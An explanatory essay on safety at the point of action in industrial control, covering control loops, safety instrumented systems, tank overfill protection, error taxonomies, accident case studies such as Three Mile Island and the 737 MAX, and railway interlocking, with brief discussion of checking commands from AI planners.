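# Safety at the point of action in industrial control, energy infrastructure and safety-critical automation

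## How does a command become a physical action in a plant?

Industrial control is the branch of engineering concerned with running physical equipment, such as valves, pumps, circuit breakers and motors, through instruments, computers and human operators. Refineries, power grids, railways, waterworks and assembly lines all depend on it. Engineers call its computers and devices operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology that handles a company's mail and invoices. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Many plants run continuously and cannot restart a frozen computer and carry on as an office can, so their operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead.

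Much of this equipment is safety-critical, meaning that a malfunction can injure people or damage the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates. The book also lists human controllers among the possible sources of harm, since they can lose track of the situation and take the wrong action. Industrial engineers have long designed for such mistakes by placing safeguards between a command and its physical effect. A safeguard is any device, program or rule at that point that can refuse, delay, override or limit the command.

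### One command, from gauge to valve

A hypothetical petrol tank at a fuel depot is 25 metres across and has a level gauge, a controller and a motor-driven inlet valve. A pipeline fills it at 500 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises about 1.7 centimetres a minute.

The gauge is a sensor that turns the height of the liquid into a signal and sends it to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level at which filling should stop. When the two match, it sends a command to the actuator, in this case the motor that turns the valve. The valve closes, the level stops rising, and the gauge sends a steady reading. This circuit is the control loop. NIST calls it a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. An open loop would run the valve on fixed settings regardless of the level, and in manual mode a person handles all the control.

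The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Each cycle is called a scan. Operators reach the controller through a screen, the human-machine interface, which displays the state of the plant and lets them change set points. When an operator clicks "close" for a valve, the click changes a value in the controller, and the program acts on that value in a later scan.

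Equipment spread over long distances needs a further layer, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre polls the field devices at intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and sends back new set points. A distributed control system does a similar job within one site. Our tank sits where the pipeline company's system meets the depot's. After the Buncefield fuel depot fire of 2005, British investigators recommended that the receiving site have final control over deliveries and be able to stop them without relying on a distant third party or a working communications link to that party.

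Each link in the chain can fail separately. For example, the controller may send the right output to a valve that has stuck. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the actuator is frequently the least reliable part of an automatic shutdown. This is one reason to fit a switch at the end of the valve's travel that shows whether the valve moved. Even a working valve should not always close quickly, because stopping a long column of moving fuel too abruptly sends a pressure surge back up the pipeline. Designers therefore sometimes slow the valve down and allow for the fuel that enters while it closes.

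The plant also keeps changing while a command is on its way. An action can therefore be admissible when it is proposed but not when it takes effect, which *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls the execution gap. In the paper's example, a planner built on a language model takes about a second to propose restarting a conveyor, and the proposal then waits for an operator to confirm it. Meanwhile, the operator pauses the line to clear a jam, so the restart is no longer admissible even though the command is still well formed.

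In their experiments on software controllers and small test rigs, a check against a copy of the plant's state always left an unprotected interval. It missed pauses that arrived between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the scan of the controller that owned the state closed the interval. The researchers state explicitly that this prototype evidence certifies nothing about safety, but it gives a concrete reason for putting the final check as close to the equipment as possible.

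### The layers above the valve

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from field devices up to the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes the model as still widely accepted.

| Level | What belongs there | At the fuel depot |
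|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, inlet valve and motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen, SCADA or distributed control system |
| 3 | Supervision of the site | Transfer planning, archive of past readings |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, stock accounts, invoices |

A customer's order at Level 4 becomes a planned transfer at Level 3, a set point at Level 2, an output at Level 1 and a turning motor at Level 0. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer in the sales office cannot connect directly to the PLC. These rules restrict who can send a command to the valve, but they don't stop a permitted sender from sending a bad one. Machine learning is already in use across the levels, with predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly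 at Levels 4 and 5.

### Two systems on one tank

The loop described so far belongs to the basic control system, which runs the plant in normal operation. HSE observes that companies install this system mainly for economic reasons. Plants also rely on a second system, the protection system, which does nothing in normal operation and takes over only to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the equipment can be left without causing harm. For the tank, this means that the inlet valve is shut and the fuel has stopped flowing. Process engineers call the protection system a safety instrumented system. According to HSE's *Functional safety*, it consists of sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that achieve the safe state.

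A protection system has similar parts to the control loop, but it needs its own set. If both systems read the same gauge and the gauge sticks, the controller keeps filling the tank and the protection system does not detect the overfill. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance that followed the Buncefield fire, therefore gives preference to overfill protection that is automatic and physically and electrically separate from the tank gauging. HSE goes further and says that a risk assessment should treat failure of the control system as a possible cause of an accident and should not count the control system as a defence. Separation does not guarantee protection, however. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* reports that Tank 912 had both a gauge and an independent high-level switch, and that both failed.

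*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides the work among a series of tank levels, which it sets from the top down. The highest is the overfill level, where fuel escapes or the tank is damaged. Some distance below it is the rated capacity, and at or below that is the high-high level, where the independent sensor acts. The next level down is the high alarm, which uses the reading from the ordinary gauge, and below that is the normal fill level, where routine filling stops.

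The required gap between one level and the next is the filling rate multiplied by the response time, divided by the area of the tank. If someone needs 20 minutes to notice the problem, identify it, drive to a hand-operated valve and close it, our tank needs a gap of 34 centimetres. With a remotely operated valve and a two-minute response, it needs less than four. The guidance calls for using the worst combination of filling rate and response time, with an allowance for human delay, including hesitation by an operator who fears criticism for a needless shutdown. It also says that crews must not use the high alarm to end a routine filling, because this would make their first warning part of ordinary control.

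Four more terms describe what safeguards do, and all of them fit on the tank.

An **interlock** makes one action impossible while a stated condition holds. For example, the inlet valve will not open while the high-high sensor is active. Under HSE's definition, an interlock stops a hazardous action whether "an operator or process control system" attempts it.

A **permissive** is a condition that must be shown to be true before an action can start. For example, a transfer cannot begin until the gauge shows room for the whole delivery. A permissive sounds similar to an interlock, but the two can behave differently when a sensor fails. A permissive blocks the start if its signal is missing, whereas a carelessly built interlock may treat a missing signal as the absence of danger and allow the action.

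A **trip** is an automatic shutdown triggered by a measured limit, such as the high-high sensor closing the valve. HSE wants trips to stay tripped until someone resets them, unless there is a good reason otherwise. A trip that cleared itself would reopen the valve as soon as the level dropped a little, while the original fault remained.

**Fail-safe** equipment goes to its safe state when it loses power or signal, or when a component fails. For example, air pressure or electricity can hold a valve open against a spring, so that the spring closes it if the cable is cut. Many older tanks have motorised valves that stay where they are when the power fails. Where replacing such a valve is not reasonably practicable, the fallback in the British guidance is fire-protected cables and more frequent testing.

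### What a later command can undo

A mistaken command does little harm if a later command can correct it. Whether that is possible depends on the physics of the process, and three grades of reversibility are enough to describe the cases.

In the mildest grade, the next command undoes the action. If someone opens the inlet valve of a half-empty tank by mistake, they can close it again without loss. In the middle grade, recovery costs money. If an operator sends diesel into a petrol tank, no command can separate the two, and the company has to reprocess the mixture or sell it as a cheaper product. In the last grade, recovery is impossible, as when a petrol tank overflows, the vapour ignites and people die.

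The longer a command is delayed, the less it can undo. Suppose the inlet valve on a petrol tank is still open as the level passes its normal stopping point, 60 centimetres below the overfill level. For about 35 minutes, a "close" command fully corrects the error. After that, more than eight cubic metres of petrol escape every minute, and closing the valve only limits how much has to be cleaned up. Once the vapour has ignited, the command comes too late to protect anyone already caught in the fire.

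This makes it hard to list irreversible commands in advance. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, legal, financial or political, and gives examples such as the use of force or the release of self-replicating code. The definition suits the tank better than a list of examples would, because the harm there may become irreversible when a valve is left open too long, without any further command.

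Some irreversible events have no such run-up. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on finance, models the irreversible step as instantaneous and its likelihood as unaffected by monitoring. On those assumptions, watching and reacting cannot help, and the remedy is to change the action itself by adding a settlement delay, requiring confirmation or committing in stages. Ignition fits that model, but overfilling a tank does not, because the empty space at the top gives the depot time to intervene, as a settlement delay does for a bank.

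### Checking the action or improving the decision-maker

Trips and interlocks are examples of execution-level safety, which means checking or limiting an action at the point where it reaches the equipment, whatever reasoning produced it. Another approach is to improve the decision-maker, through training, clearer screens and more sleep for a human operator, or through better training data, alignment work and testing for an AI system. Plants use both approaches, but their final safeguards do not depend on how good the decision-maker is.

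Shu and Wei write the chance of at least one irreversible loss in N independent actions, each with probability p of causing one, as 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a controller causes such a loss on average once in 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one loss over 100,000 actions is 63 per cent. Adding a safeguard that misses one dangerous command in a hundred cuts that chance to about 1 per cent, provided the safeguard's failures are independent of the controller's. Making the controller a hundred times more reliable would achieve the same reduction, but someone would then have to demonstrate that reliability.

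Shu and Wei conclude that safety does not require proof that an AI system is always correct, provided the system has no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources and no freedom to expand its own powers. They prove that human institutions keep control under these conditions, but the theorem adds little because the conditions come close to assuming the result. The ban on direct control of critical resources is also stricter than industrial practice. Shu and Wei count energy controls among those resources, whereas a depot lets a fallible controller operate the inlet valve all day and puts the safeguard at the limit.

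The weakness of the industrial approach is that a safeguard covers only the hazards that someone foresaw and found a way to measure. The high-high trip will stop an overfill by a confused operator, a faulty PLC or a language model, but it won't stop any of them from putting diesel in the petrol tank if the level stays below the trip point.

How much that weakness matters depends on whether industrial failures are executional rather than cognitive, a claim that needs testing. It holds that people and controllers mostly make correct decisions, which then fail to be carried out properly. A valve that sticks after a correct "close" command clearly fits the claim, while an operator who misreads the screen and keeps filling a full tank clearly does not. Other cases are harder to classify. A controller with a stuck gauge responds correctly to a false reading, and D'Agati and colleagues' conveyor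 command was right when the planner issued it but wrong a moment later. If the claim is true, better decision-makers would prevent few accidents, and safety work should focus on the valve. If it is false, the trip can still close the valve when an operator makes a mistake, but only if someone anticipated that mistake and installed a sensor to detect it.

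## Are industrial accidents failures of execution or of thinking?

The claim that industrial failures are executional rather than cognitive can mean three things. The causal reading is that someone made the right plan, but it went wrong on its way to the equipment. The intervention reading is that a safeguard can stop harm at the equipment, however bad the plan was, because harm occurs only when some piece of equipment acts. The remedy reading is that better reasoning would not have prevented the accident.

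One of these readings can easily be true of an accident when another is false. If an operator misunderstands an order and sends diesel into the petrol tank, the causal reading is false, because the plan was wrong and the valve worked correctly. The intervention reading may be true, since a density meter on the pipeline could have kept the valve shut. The remedy reading is false, because an operator who understood the order would have chosen another tank.

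### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A widely used way to separate errors of execution from errors of thinking comes from the British psychologist James Reason's *The Human Contribution* (2008), which sorts errors by what the person intended. If the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse, which is a failure of execution or memory. If the action went as planned but still missed its goal, the plan was inadequate, and Reason calls the error a mistake.

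Reason's examples come from medicine. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. Such mistakes involve misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one or failing to apply a good one. A junior doctor who doesn't know that these patients need a different dose has made a knowledge-based mistake, which people make in situations that are new to them.

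All four can happen at the fuel depot. An operator makes a slip if they mean to close the valve on one tank but click on the valve of the tank next to it, and has a lapse if they mean to close it after a phone call but forget. An operator who stops every delivery by the clock makes a rule-based mistake on a day when the pipeline is running faster than usual. If the gauge sticks, an operator who has never seen that happen may make a knowledge-based mistake and conclude that the fuel is going to another tank.

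Slips and lapses happen in routine work, which people do well because they no longer think about it. Skill therefore does little to prevent them, and an expert can click on the wrong valve as easily as a novice. Reason advises changing the conditions of work, since nobody can change human fallibility. British studies of trains passing red signals support this advice. A very large proportion of the cases occurred at relatively few signals, which suggests that the signals were hard to see more than that the drivers were careless.

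Mistakes are harder to notice than slips. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, observes that mistakes can go undetected for long periods and that people may disagree about them even after they are found. An operator who clicks on the wrong tank can see that the screen doesn't show what they intended, whereas one who follows a bad plan sees each step go as intended. Any count of errors is therefore likely to miss more mistakes than slips, which makes the causal reading look better supported than it is.

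The boundary is also blurred in places. Reason classes misread signals as failures of execution, as when a train driver sees a red light as green because it has always been green before. By that rule, an operator who misreads the screen and keeps filling a full tank has made an execution error, although most people would call it an error of thought. HSE concedes in its guidance on human failure that some errors are hard to place in a single category. Omissions are especially hard to classify. If an operator leaves a valve open, they may never have realised that it needed closing, may have realised it and forgotten, or may have skipped the step while doing the rest of the job.

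### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when no component fails. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

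The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people, is harder to classify because both execution and thinking failed. Execution failed when the crew member who should have closed the bow doors slept through the task in his cabin. The first officer had left the deck early to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light to show their position. Once water came in, it ran to one side because the open car deck had no dividers. Leveson argues that the people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each decided sensibly on the information they had. The faulty thinking was spread over so many people that none of them could have corrected it alone.

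She instead treats safety as a control problem, in which the controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. The controller chooses its commands using a model of the process, such as an operator's belief about how full the tank is. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) notes that accidents often occur when that model is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a practical method based on the theory. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control loops, and then determine when each command would be unsafe.

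An unsafe control action is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context matters because designers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe, and the tank's inlet valve can illustrate each.

| What goes wrong | At the tank | What a safeguard would have to do |
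|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | It never sends "close", and the tank overflows | Close the valve itself |
| The controller gives a command that creates the hazard | It sends "open" when the tank is already full | Refuse the command |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sends "open" before the crew has shut the tank's drain, and petrol runs out at the bottom | Hold the command until a switch confirms that the drain is shut |
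| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It cuts power to the valve's motor halfway through closing, and fuel keeps flowing in | Keep the motor running until a switch at the end of its travel confirms closure |

A device that can only refuse commands is no use when the controller never sends "close", so the tank needs a trip as well as an interlock. This also corrects the intervention reading, which suggests that harm always starts with an action, because harm at the tank can come from a failure to act.

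The table deliberately leaves out why the controller went wrong. Leveson and Thomas leave causes to the last step of the method, where analysts write scenarios. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command, for instance because of false feedback or inadequate requirements. Others explain how equipment might fail to carry out a safe one, as happened at the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, when the protection system correctly sent a shutdown command and the breakers did not open. The causal reading fits cases like this best.

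Leveson's theory cannot settle whether accidents come mostly from failures of execution or of thinking, because it is broad enough to describe a stuck valve, a sleeping sailor and a bad regulation all as inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas present this breadth as an advantage, and it is one for an engineer looking for hazards. Finding out which kind of failure is more common requires counting the accidents of each kind.

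### What 34 incidents can show

Engineers often cite a count from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail that was first published in 1995. It analyses 34 incidents and assigns each to the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, gives the shares, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

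| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 14.7% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% | 2 |

A specification states what a control system must do and under which conditions. In some of the 15 incidents, engineers had not analysed the hazards of the equipment thoroughly enough. In others, they had not worked out what one critical failure of the control system would mean for the specification. Both are failures of thinking that happened before anyone built anything. Even if every incident from installation, operation and later changes was purely a failure of execution, those would make up only 14 of the 34 incidents, or 41 per cent.

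One of the incidents shows how rough this sorting is. At a computer-controlled chemical plant, a gas valve on a reactor opened without a command from any operator or program. The vent line ruptured and released noxious gas. Investigators traced the fault to a missing ground connection on a circuit card. Without that connection, the card's address was not unique, so the card responded to messages meant for a different one. The fault had been present since the system was commissioned six years earlier, but it did not show until a particular combination of plant states triggered it.

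HSE classed this as a failure of installation, and it is a very strong case for the causal reading because the design called for a connection that an installer left out. But the account that Brazendale reproduces also criticises the inspectors who missed this before delivery, and the designers who let a safety-related system depend on a single bit. Another analyst could have classed the same incident under design.

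The way the sample was chosen and its size are stronger reasons for caution. HSE describes the booklet as a set of case studies showing that obvious defects could have been prevented. Choosing cases this way suits teaching but biases the statistics towards incidents with a clear lesson. All 34 incidents also involved control systems, so the sample is of little use for studying corroded pipes, or errors operators made while the control system worked as intended. Brazendale acknowledges that the sample is too small for the results to be statistically significant. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of specification errors would run from about 29 to 61 per cent.

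Hindsight also biases judgements about the cause of an accident. Anyone who knows how an accident happened can usually write a specification that would have prevented it, so "inadequate specification" is an easy verdict to reach. "Operator error" is an equally easy one. Leveson cites the common statement that pilots cause 70 to 80 per cent of aircraft accidents, and notes that the less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator. The US Air Force blamed its pilots for most of its crashes in the 1950s and 1960s. It began to take system design seriously only when it developed ballistic missiles, which had no pilots, so their repeated explosions could not be attributed to pilot error.

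So the 44 per cent does not measure industry at large. HSE maintains that the findings remain valid, and Brazendale points to studies of software in which specification errors account for most faults, but the booklet is still a collection of cases for teaching, not a survey. It can nevertheless refute a general claim. If industrial failures were executional in the causal sense, there should be few cases in which the equipment did what its designers had specified and the specification was wrong. Without an exhaustive search, HSE found 15 cases in which a faulty specification was the primary cause.

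### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, began before dawn on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened. The reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

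An indicator light in the control room made the operators think the valve had closed. Leveson explains that the light was wired to show that the valve had received the order to close, and that the operators had no direct indication of its position. Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water. The operators' instruments suggested that the system held too much water, which they had been trained to avoid, so they reduced the flow, and part of the reactor's core melted.

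The causal reading fits only the first event, when the control system gave a correct command and the valve did not carry it out. After that, the light showed the command, as its designers intended, and the operators reduced the flow of water, as they intended. In Reason's terms, the operators made a rule-based mistake by applying a rule that normally protects the plant in a situation where it endangered it. Leveson counts following the utility's procedures among their major mistakes, so executing those procedures more faithfully would not have helped.

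Better reasoning would have prevented most of the damage at Three Mile Island. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected that the relief valve was leaking and ordered a second valve behind it closed, which stopped the leak. He had the same equipment as the operators already there, who could have stopped the leak at the start if they had reached the same conclusion. Still, it would be unfair for a safety case to depend on operators realizing at four in the morning that an indicator light is misleading.

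The case gives more support to the intervention reading. The emergency pumps were an automatic safeguard, and they responded correctly without having to diagnose the valve. They failed to protect the core because the operators had the authority to override them. Whether operators should be able to do that when they are wrong is a hard question, because sometimes the automation is wrong instead.

Leveson describes an Air Force system with the same flaw in a simpler setting. It had two relief valves, and the operator was supposed to open the second if the first failed. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, both of its indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The lights showed only that power had reached it. The operator believed the valve had opened and did not open the second, and the system exploded. In an extensive risk assessment of the design, engineers had correctly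 judged that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered how the lights were wired.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft carried a program called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the model's larger engines changed how the plane handled. When a sensor on the nose showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.

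Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On both flights, that sensor read far too high. The program pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and after a pause the program pushed it down again. This cycle repeated until the pilots lost control.

Very little of this was a failure of execution. In the Indonesian case, a repair shop did make an execution error when it miscalibrated the sensor, and that error set off everything else. But the computer ran its program correctly, and the motor turned the stabiliser as commanded. The faults were a specification that let one false reading move the stabiliser repeatedly, and Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, MCAS had a wrong model of the aircraft, so it gave a command that would have been safe in another context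 but was unsafe in this one.

A correct diagnosis helps only while someone can still act on it. It was enough the day before the Indonesian crash, when a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then their aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. The same limit applies to the petrol tank once it has begun to overflow.

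Before the US regulator let the aircraft fly again in 2020, Boeing changed the program so that it compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the control column. All three changes limit the command at the point of action, and none gives the program a better model of flight, which is good evidence for the intervention reading. However, Boeing could have included the same checks before the first crash, and leaving them out was a failure of thinking.

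### What remains of the claim

Failures of execution and failures of thinking both cause industrial accidents. Some accidents happen because a valve sticks or an installer leaves out a connection. But bad specifications, misleading displays and wrong beliefs about the state of the plant also cause serious accidents, even when every part works as its designers intended. Nobody has shown the proportions across industry, and it is doubtful that anyone could, because the classification depends so much on the analyst.

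The remedy reading holds mainly for slips and lapses. In the nineteenth century, American railway workers stepped between wagons to couple them by hand, and many of them died. Railway managers blamed the deaths on negligence and thought they could do nothing except tell the men to be more careful. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, and by June 1896 the death rate had dropped by 35 per cent, according to a *Scientific American* article that Leveson quotes. The workers didn't need to reason better. But somebody had to think out the coupler, so even here the claim is true only of the person at the point of danger, not of designers. It doesn't hold for mistakes at all.

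The intervention reading is the most defensible of the three and the only one that execution-level safety needs. The best argument for it comes from James Reason, who holds that the harm an error does depends mostly on the circumstances and very little on the state of mind behind it. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is trivial, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a reactor can be catastrophic. Safeguards reduce harm by changing those circumstances. In an earlier model of the Therac-25 radiation machine, hardware interlocks had made software errors harmless, but the Therac-25 lacked those interlocks and the errors injured patients.

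This reading holds only if the safeguard can act as well as refuse, there is time for it to work, and someone has correctly specified what it should measure and do. The third condition is the most troublesome because writing a specification is itself a thinking task. Moving the check to the valve therefore shifts the possibility of a cognitive error to an earlier date and a different person, usually an engineer who has colleagues to review the work and more time than the operator. This is often an improvement, but an engineer's mistake stays in the safeguard through every transfer until the safeguard is needed, whereas an operator's mistake affects only one transfer.

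HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a unit for capturing petrol vapour whose designers had made its overfill protection depend on the basic control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed with it, and petrol escaped. Keeping the two systems separate had by then been standard advice for decades.

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who collected accident histories, describes a subtler error in *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?* A plant relied on its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could bring in another supply if this one failed. Somebody shut the supply off by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm could detect low pressure, as its specification required, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

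Brazendale argues that testing at the end will not find an error of this sort, because testers check the equipment against the specification. A technician who bled the pressure out of that pipe would have heard the alarm and signed it off as working.

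## How did mechanical and relay interlocks refuse dangerous commands?

An interlock is easiest to specify when the danger depends on the positions of a few moving parts, as it does at a railway junction. Movable rails called points steer each train onto one of two tracks, and signals show the driver whether to proceed. If a signaller clears the signal for the branch while the points are set for the main line, the train takes the wrong route. If the signaller clears signals for conflicting routes, trains can collide. An English railway installed the first mechanical interlocking in 1843, at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London, and John Saxby patented a way of interlocking points with signals in 1856.

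### Levers and locking bars

In a mechanical signal box, the signaller works a row of levers connected by rods and wires to the points and signals outside. Pulling a lever moves it from its normal position to its reversed position. A signal shows danger while its lever is normal.

The levers also drive a grid of steel bars called the locking bed. In a common design, each lever moves a flat blade with notches in its edge, and small steel blocks can slide sideways between neighbouring blades. To move, a signal lever must push one of these blocks into a notch on the points lever's blade. If the points are set wrongly, solid metal stops the block, and the signal lever cannot move. If the points are set correctly, the block slides into the notch and locks the points lever for as long as the signal is clear.

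A long lever gives a strong person enough force to bend or break the locking. In 1868 Saxby and his partner Farmer patented a design in which the locking engages as soon as the signaller grips the lever's catch, before they can put any weight on the lever itself. By 1873 the London and North Western Railway had 13,000 levers with this kind of locking.

### A locking table for one junction

Engineers write the rules for a signal box as a locking table. Six levers are enough to control a junction where a single line from the west divides into a main line and a branch.

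| Lever | What it works | What must hold before it can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal from the west to the main line | 3 normal, 4 reversed, 5 normal |
| 2 | Signal from the west to the branch | 3 reversed, 4 reversed, 6 normal |
| 3 | Points (normal for the main line, reversed for the branch) | 4 normal |
| 4 | Bolt that holds the points still (reversed when bolted) | 1, 2, 5 and 6 normal |
| 5 | Signal from the main line to the west | 3 normal, 4 reversed, 1 normal |
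| 6 | Signal from the branch to the west | 3 reversed, 4 reversed, 2 normal |

To send a train to the branch, the signaller starts with every lever normal. Lever 2, which clears the signal, stays locked until the signaller has pulled lever 3 to set the points and then lever 4 to bolt them. To change the points again, the signaller has to undo these steps in the opposite order, so the signal returns to danger before the points can be unbolted and moved.

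Levers 1 and 2 require opposite positions of the points, so the table has no separate rule against pulling both. Levers 1 and 5 do need a rule, because both work with the points set for the main line and pulling both would bring two trains head-on.

Six levers with two positions each have 64 combinations, and the locking allows eight of them. In two of the eight, the points are free to move and every signal is at danger. In the other six, the points are bolted and at most one signal is clear. A tester can try all 64 combinations by hand. Severn Bridge Junction in Shrewsbury has 180 levers, which is far too many to test this way, so in a box of that size testers have to go through the table row by row.

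The locking bed checks the positions of the rails only indirectly, through the positions of the levers. If the rod to the points breaks, the lever can move while the points stay where they are. The bolt gives some protection, because it fits only when the points have moved all the way across. Later installations with electric or compressed-air motors kept the next lever locked until a signal came back from the points themselves. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such signal showing the position of their relief valve.

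A purely mechanical frame also cannot detect trains, so nothing in the table stops a signaller from putting lever 2 back, releasing the bolt and moving the points while a train is still passing over them.

### Armagh

For decades, British railway inspectors urged companies to adopt interlocking, better brakes and the block system, which allows a train into a section of track only after the previous train has left it. The inspectors could not require these safeguards until 1889.

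On 12 June that year, a Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The Board of Trade's accident report describes a heavily loaded train of 15 vehicles with a non-automatic vacuum brake that worked only when connected to the engine. A railway official on board decided to take the front of the train ahead and come back for the rest. Once the crew uncoupled the last ten vehicles, only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held them. The front part rolled back slightly as it started and nudged them. They ran down the hill into the next train, and 80 people died.

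That train was there because the staff at Armagh had waited 20 minutes and assumed the line was clear. According to figures an MP put to the government, recorded in Hansard, the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles. In Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, the minister confirmed to another MP that the same inspector had warned the company about the brake eleven years earlier. After two parts of a divided train collided, the inspector had told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision.

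Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* within twelve weeks of the Armagh accident. The Act let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt the block system, interlock their points and signals, and fit better brakes to passenger trains. The Board's orders made all three compulsory in practice. Interlocking would not have prevented the accident that prompted the law, because wrongly set points had played no part in it.

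John Brunner, an MP, objected that passengers would be safer if the people who understood railways best continued to choose the equipment. His worry about detailed regulation was reasonable, but this company had understood the danger for eleven years and kept the same brake.

The Act required a brake that was "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". Vacuum or compressed air holds such brakes off, so they come on automatically when a train divides. They would have held the ten vehicles on the hill despite the official's bad plan.

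### The track circuit

The track circuit applies the same principle to information about whether a track is occupied. Engineers insulate a length of track from its neighbours, then connect a battery across the two rails at one end and a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other. When the track is empty, current flows along one rail, through the relay's coil and back along the other rail. The coil holds the relay's contacts closed, which means "clear". When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and create an easier path for the current. The relay loses its current and its contacts fall open under their own weight, which means "occupied".

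A broken wire, a flat battery or a snapped rail has the same effect as a train, because each cuts off the current to the relay. If a train switched the relay on instead, the system would work equally well while nothing was broken, but a broken wire would make the track appear empty even with a train on it. Nobody would find the fault until a signaller sent a second train into the section.

The circuit can still fail unsafely. Rust on the rails can insulate them from a train's wheels, so the train doesn't cut off current to the relay and the track reads as clear. Where rust is likely, engineers add treadles, which detect each wheel mechanically. The design also assumes that stopping is safe, which is usually true for trains but not for an aircraft in flight.

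Relays could also replace the locking bed. To clear a signal, current has to pass through a chain of contacts, one for each condition in the locking table and one for each track circuit on the route. If any contact is open, the signal stays at danger. The first interlocking made entirely of relays opened in Lincoln, Nebraska, in 1929.

Once the circuits could detect trains, engineers could also guard against a signaller changing their mind after clearing a signal. If the signaller returns the signal to danger when an approaching train is too close, the train can't stop in time. Approach locking therefore keeps the points where they are until the train has passed or has had enough time to stop.

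### One key, one order of steps

Some equipment is too far apart for a locking bed to connect. In 1875, James Annett of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway patented a way to interlock such equipment with a portable key. Two devices had locks that shared one key, and the key came out of a lock only when that lock was locked, so only one device could be free at a time. Electrical engineers use the same idea, called a trapped-key interlock, to protect people who work on high-voltage switchgear.

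A technician who needs to get inside a switchgear cubicle must first open the circuit breaker, which can interrupt a heavy current. They then open the disconnector, which leaves a gap in the circuit but would draw a dangerous arc if opened under load. Next they close an earthing switch, which connects the dead conductors to the ground and would cause a short circuit if the circuit were still live. They should open the door only after these three steps.

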